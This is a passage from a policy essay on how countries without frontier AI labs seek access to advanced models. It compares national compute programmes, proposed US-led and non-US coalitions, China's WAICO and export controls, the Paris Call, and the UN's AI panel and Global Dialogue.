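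The three programmes in the table illustrate the scale. The last column estimates how long each programme's chips would take to perform 10^26 calculations. The American diffusion rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of models trained with more than that number. The estimates assume that every chip matches an H100 and runs at 40% of its rated speed.

| Programme | Budget | Chips | Time for 10^26 calculations |
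|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, opened in July 2025 | £225 million | 5,448 | About 18 months |
| The IndiaAI Mission, from 2024 | 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, which also pays for data, models and training | About 38,000 by late 2025 | About 11 weeks |
| The EU's planned AI gigafactories, announced in February 2025 | A €20 billion fund for four sites | About 100,000 at each | About four weeks at each |

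The Indian estimate is too optimistic because the chips could not easily work together on one model. They are of several makes and sit in different companies' data centres, which rent them cheaply to start-ups and researchers. In April 2025 the government promised one start-up, Sarvam AI, the use of 4,096 H100s for six months to build a national language model. At the same 40% rate, these could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 calculations, slightly more than GPT-4 needed. Sarvam would also benefit from improvements in training methods since 2023, as would everyone else.

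The European sites would be much closer to the scale of the leading companies, but Elon Musk's xAI had already installed about 100,000 H100s at a single site in Memphis in 2024.

Britain and India bought mostly American-designed chips, and no European company could yet fill a gigafactory with its own. The United States could therefore refuse the next order, but it would find it much harder to stop machines already running in Bristol. National compute thus protects a country against a sudden cut-off for the few years before the chips go out of date. This gain in capability comes from ownership, not from any right another state has granted.

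Many other programmes have produced less. Stanford's program reports a significant gap between ambitious national strategies and the capacity to carry them out, with many strategies lacking clear funding and technical expertise. It adds that governments often haven't worked out which uses of AI need a frontier model and which need only a "good enough" one. The Brazilian hospital group may not need a frontier model for patient records, but its security staff might still want the strongest model available to find flaws in the hospital's software before an attacker with a similar model does.

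### An alliance led by the United States

The heads of two leading developers proposed instead that other countries join the United States. On 17 June 2026, five days after the order against Anthropic, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had lunch with President Trump, President Macron and about a dozen other technology executives at the G7 summit. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Sam Altman suggested an international forum for testing models. According to the article's headline, Canada said yes to the coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

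Amodei had a commercial interest in the idea, because Anthropic's two best products were switched off at the time and rules agreed among allies might have made another such order less likely. But joining a coalition that sets standards would not entitle a country to use any model. Canada could help write the rules for testing a model, and its hospitals could still be barred from using it.

Stanford's program considers a different bargain, in which the United States promises a country continued access to frontier AI in return for commitments on safety and security. Such a promise is hard to believe so soon after the June order, and the program reports that other countries often don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner. It argues that without trust, a promise matters less than what each side could do to the other. The bargain therefore looks most workable with countries that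 have something Washington wants, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy, but it is unclear what Kenya could offer.

Governments also disagree about what the commitments would be worth. Officials in many poorer countries regard catastrophic risks from AI as remote and worry more about job losses and dependence on foreign companies. Their governments could therefore find it easy to make promises about safety, but they would have little reason to spend money on keeping them.

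Some philanthropic organisations have brokered agreements between American labs and poorer countries for particular uses of AI. These can put a useful model into a clinic sooner than a treaty could. Stanford's program doubts anyone yet knows whether such case-by-case deals can grow into something larger.

### Coalitions without the United States

Countries that do not trust an American promise could try to ensure that the United States would lose something by breaking it. They might control minerals or cheap electricity that AI companies need, or have a market too large for those companies to give up. But Stanford's program points out that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers.

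Middle powers, countries with some economic weight but not leading in frontier AI, could also build a "third stack" that combines open models with chips from various makers, as an alternative to buying everything from American or Chinese companies. To make it worthwhile for suppliers, the members would have to agree on standards and pool their purchases. Stanford's program warns that Washington might see such a group as a threat and offer its members separate deals to break it up.

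An example with invented numbers shows how well that could work. Suppose a shared system would be worth 10 to each member if the group held together and 2 if it collapsed, while a separate deal with Washington would be worth 6. A country should refuse the deal only if it thinks the group is more than 50% likely to survive. If there are ten other members, each with an independent 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is only 35%. If the group could survive losing any two of them, its chance of surviving would be 93%.

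A coalition would be much safer if it did not depend on any single member. That is difficult to arrange when most of its bargaining power comes from one country, as it does with the Netherlands and its chip-making machines.

Smaller countries made a more modest proposal at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026. Participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

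A shared pool of chips could help members use AI more than build it. With 1,000 H100s, a region could hold about 55 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, enough for a good deal of work in schools and clinics. Training a model with 10^26 calculations would take the same chips about eight years. Members would also need rules for allocating the chips when demand exceeds supply. The summit's final text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments and investors to put more money into AI in poorer countries but does not oblige any of them to pay.

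A multi-sovereign plan at the other extreme would rely on threats as well as pooled resources. France, Britain, the EU or any other willing states would start an organisation open to every country. It would eventually hold most of the world's frontier chips in a few secure sites and coordinate AI development there. The organisation and each of its members could halt dangerous work. States would announce in advance which projects elsewhere would lead them to intervene, starting with mild measures and going as far as unilateral action in extreme cases.

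The plan would give middle powers much more control over frontier AI than any declaration has, but it would only let them stop AI and would not give them a right to use it. Most frontier chips belong to American and Chinese companies, so the American or Chinese government would have to consent or give in to pressure. European states that rely on American troops for their defence would risk a great deal by threatening an American data centre.

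### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has offered poorer countries a permanent body of their own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Togo, signed at the end of the month, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai. By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members. China is the only member named in these reports that has a frontier developer.

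President Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South (the world's poorer countries). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the launch and said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His statement describes well WAICO's appeal to a government that the G7 would never consult.

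WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Many earlier declarations had similar aims, and none of these aims gives members a right to a model or a chip. The organisation is also at an early stage. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said on 9 November that China was the first member to ratify the agreement and would now work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical help for poorer countries (Yicai).

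While recruiting members, China was tightening control of its own models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) describes the meetings that the Commerce Ministry held with AI companies around June. One source said officials considered making any leak of private AI technology an offence under China's strict national security law. Any limits on foreign access might apply only to future models. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

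The draft controls that followed on 16 October were milder than some of these ideas. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), asked for public comments by 15 November and in the meantime required exporters to register before selling any of the listed technologies abroad or licensing them for use there. Exporters have to give the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to an account linked to state television that ChinaTechNews.com cites in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

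The ministry told journalists that the simplified licences for open-source exports would be automatic, and that companies could use them almost as soon as they applied. Small versions of restricted models that run on a customer's own device would need no licence. So the Brazilian hospital group might run a small Chinese model on its own computers without a licence, but the supplier of a large restricted model would need permission to install it there.

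The ministry also promised WAICO members "more convenience and support" for technology exports that help them build their AI capacity, share technology or draw up common rules. No other international offer so far comes as close to privileged access. It could be valuable to a member such as Iran, which American law cuts off from most alternatives. But China would decide which exports qualified, and it could withdraw its support from a member that displeased it. Tanzania would then be in much the same position with Beijing as the Emirates are with Washington, but it would have less to offer in return.

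American restrictions on access to AI may have encouraged China's controls. Potkin's sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China, and the October draft would restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws, which is what Mythos does best. If so, the American restrictions reduced other countries' access to Chinese AI as well as American AI.

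### The Paris Call

Macron tried to get developers and governments to agree on safety without waiting for Washington or Beijing. On 9 November 2026 he hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), included six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral. By the next day, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI.

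The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The signatories include the American companies with the strongest models but not the US government, which can order those companies to deny foreigners access.

In the declaration's opening, signatories say they want AI to be "widely available to all", but none of their commitments concerns availability. They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a shared public collection of test methods and results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate". The declaration sets no deadlines, and signatories commit only to "exploring" whether a new mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help.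 Stanciuc notes the lack of shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

Shared test results could still help Sierra Leone, which has no institute able to examine a frontier model. Another commitment could hurt countries in its position. Developers promise to be able to shut down any model within their control, which is a sensible precaution against an AI system that misbehaves. But the same ability, which worried foreign governments in June, would also let a developer cut off a hospital that rents the model.

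### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and American opposition

The United Nations includes nearly every state, but its new AI bodies can only inform and discuss. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two of them without a vote, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's experts assess existing research on AI's opportunities and risks and write a yearly summary meant to be relevant to policy without recommending any. They do not cover military AI. The Dialogue brings governments, companies and others together once a year, first in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel was to present its first report. Each meeting results in a summary by its chairs rather than a treaty.

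The United States opposed even this panel, voting against its members in February 2026. Only Paraguay joined it, and the General Assembly approved the members 117 to 2. The November committee vote on the UN's wider role in AI was much closer, so governments agree more readily on having experts study AI than on where to negotiate about it. The panel gives countries without a frontier lab an assessment that no American or Chinese company wrote, but it cannot give them access to a model or make a company disclose one it has kept to itself.

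At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Unlike the Paris Call, his appeal includes a deadline, but a Secretary-General cannot impose one. Even if governments met it, the framework would cover safety, and access to the models would still depend on their owners.

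Four days before Guterres spoke, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. In September he had brought together leading executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports. This position allows voluntary testing and deals with particular countries, but not a binding right of access, which would regulate the American government as well as American companies.

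The United States has been more willing to hold one-on-one talks with China, its main rival. In September the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, which would benefit everyone. But other states are not part of the talks, and the two countries have little reason to use them to discuss sharing the technology.

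### Whether exclusion produces rivals

These responses support two different readings. In the more hopeful one, a state that shuts others out gives them a reason to work together, and their coalition eventually ends the monopoly. European governments built Airbus together when American companies dominated the airliner market. WAICO's growth from 29 to 38 members in under four months, and the interest in a third stack, could be the start of a similar coalition.

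The timing doesn't fit this very well. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had announced in 2023, and the Indian, British and European chip programmes all began before the June ban. Earlier American chip controls may have encouraged some of them, but commercial ambition would explain much of the spending anyway. No new coalition had built a frontier model by December 2026. The main obstacle to an American monopoly was still a single rival country that American controls had pushed towards self-reliance, much as Britain built its own bomb after 1946.

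The second reading is that governments trust their own capacity more than any norm, because they sign declarations but put their money into chips. This fits what the Paris signatories have done, since Britain and France both pay for national computing power. However, a government could sensibly pay for its own capacity while believing that a norm of continued supply will probably hold. Suppose a cut-off from foreign AI would cost a country $10 billion, and its government thinks the norm is 95% likely to hold each year. The expected loss is still $500 million a year. India's AI programme costs about $250 million a year, so a programme of that size would cover its cost if it prevented half of that loss.

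The second reading also exaggerates how self-reliant these countries are. India's chips come mostly from companies that need the US government's permission to export, so Indian planners still have to trust others, even if only to trust that Nvidia will want to sell to a large market. Still, the second reading describes events up to December 2026 better than the first. Outside the two leading countries, capability has increased mainly where a government bought machines or someone downloaded a model, and hardly at all because of international promises.

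The EU is a partial exception, because its gigafactories would pool money from 27 countries. It already has a common budget and institutions that could enforce an agreement among its members. Britain, Japan and Canada would have to create these before they could pool their money in the same way, and the United States might offer any of them a better deal first.
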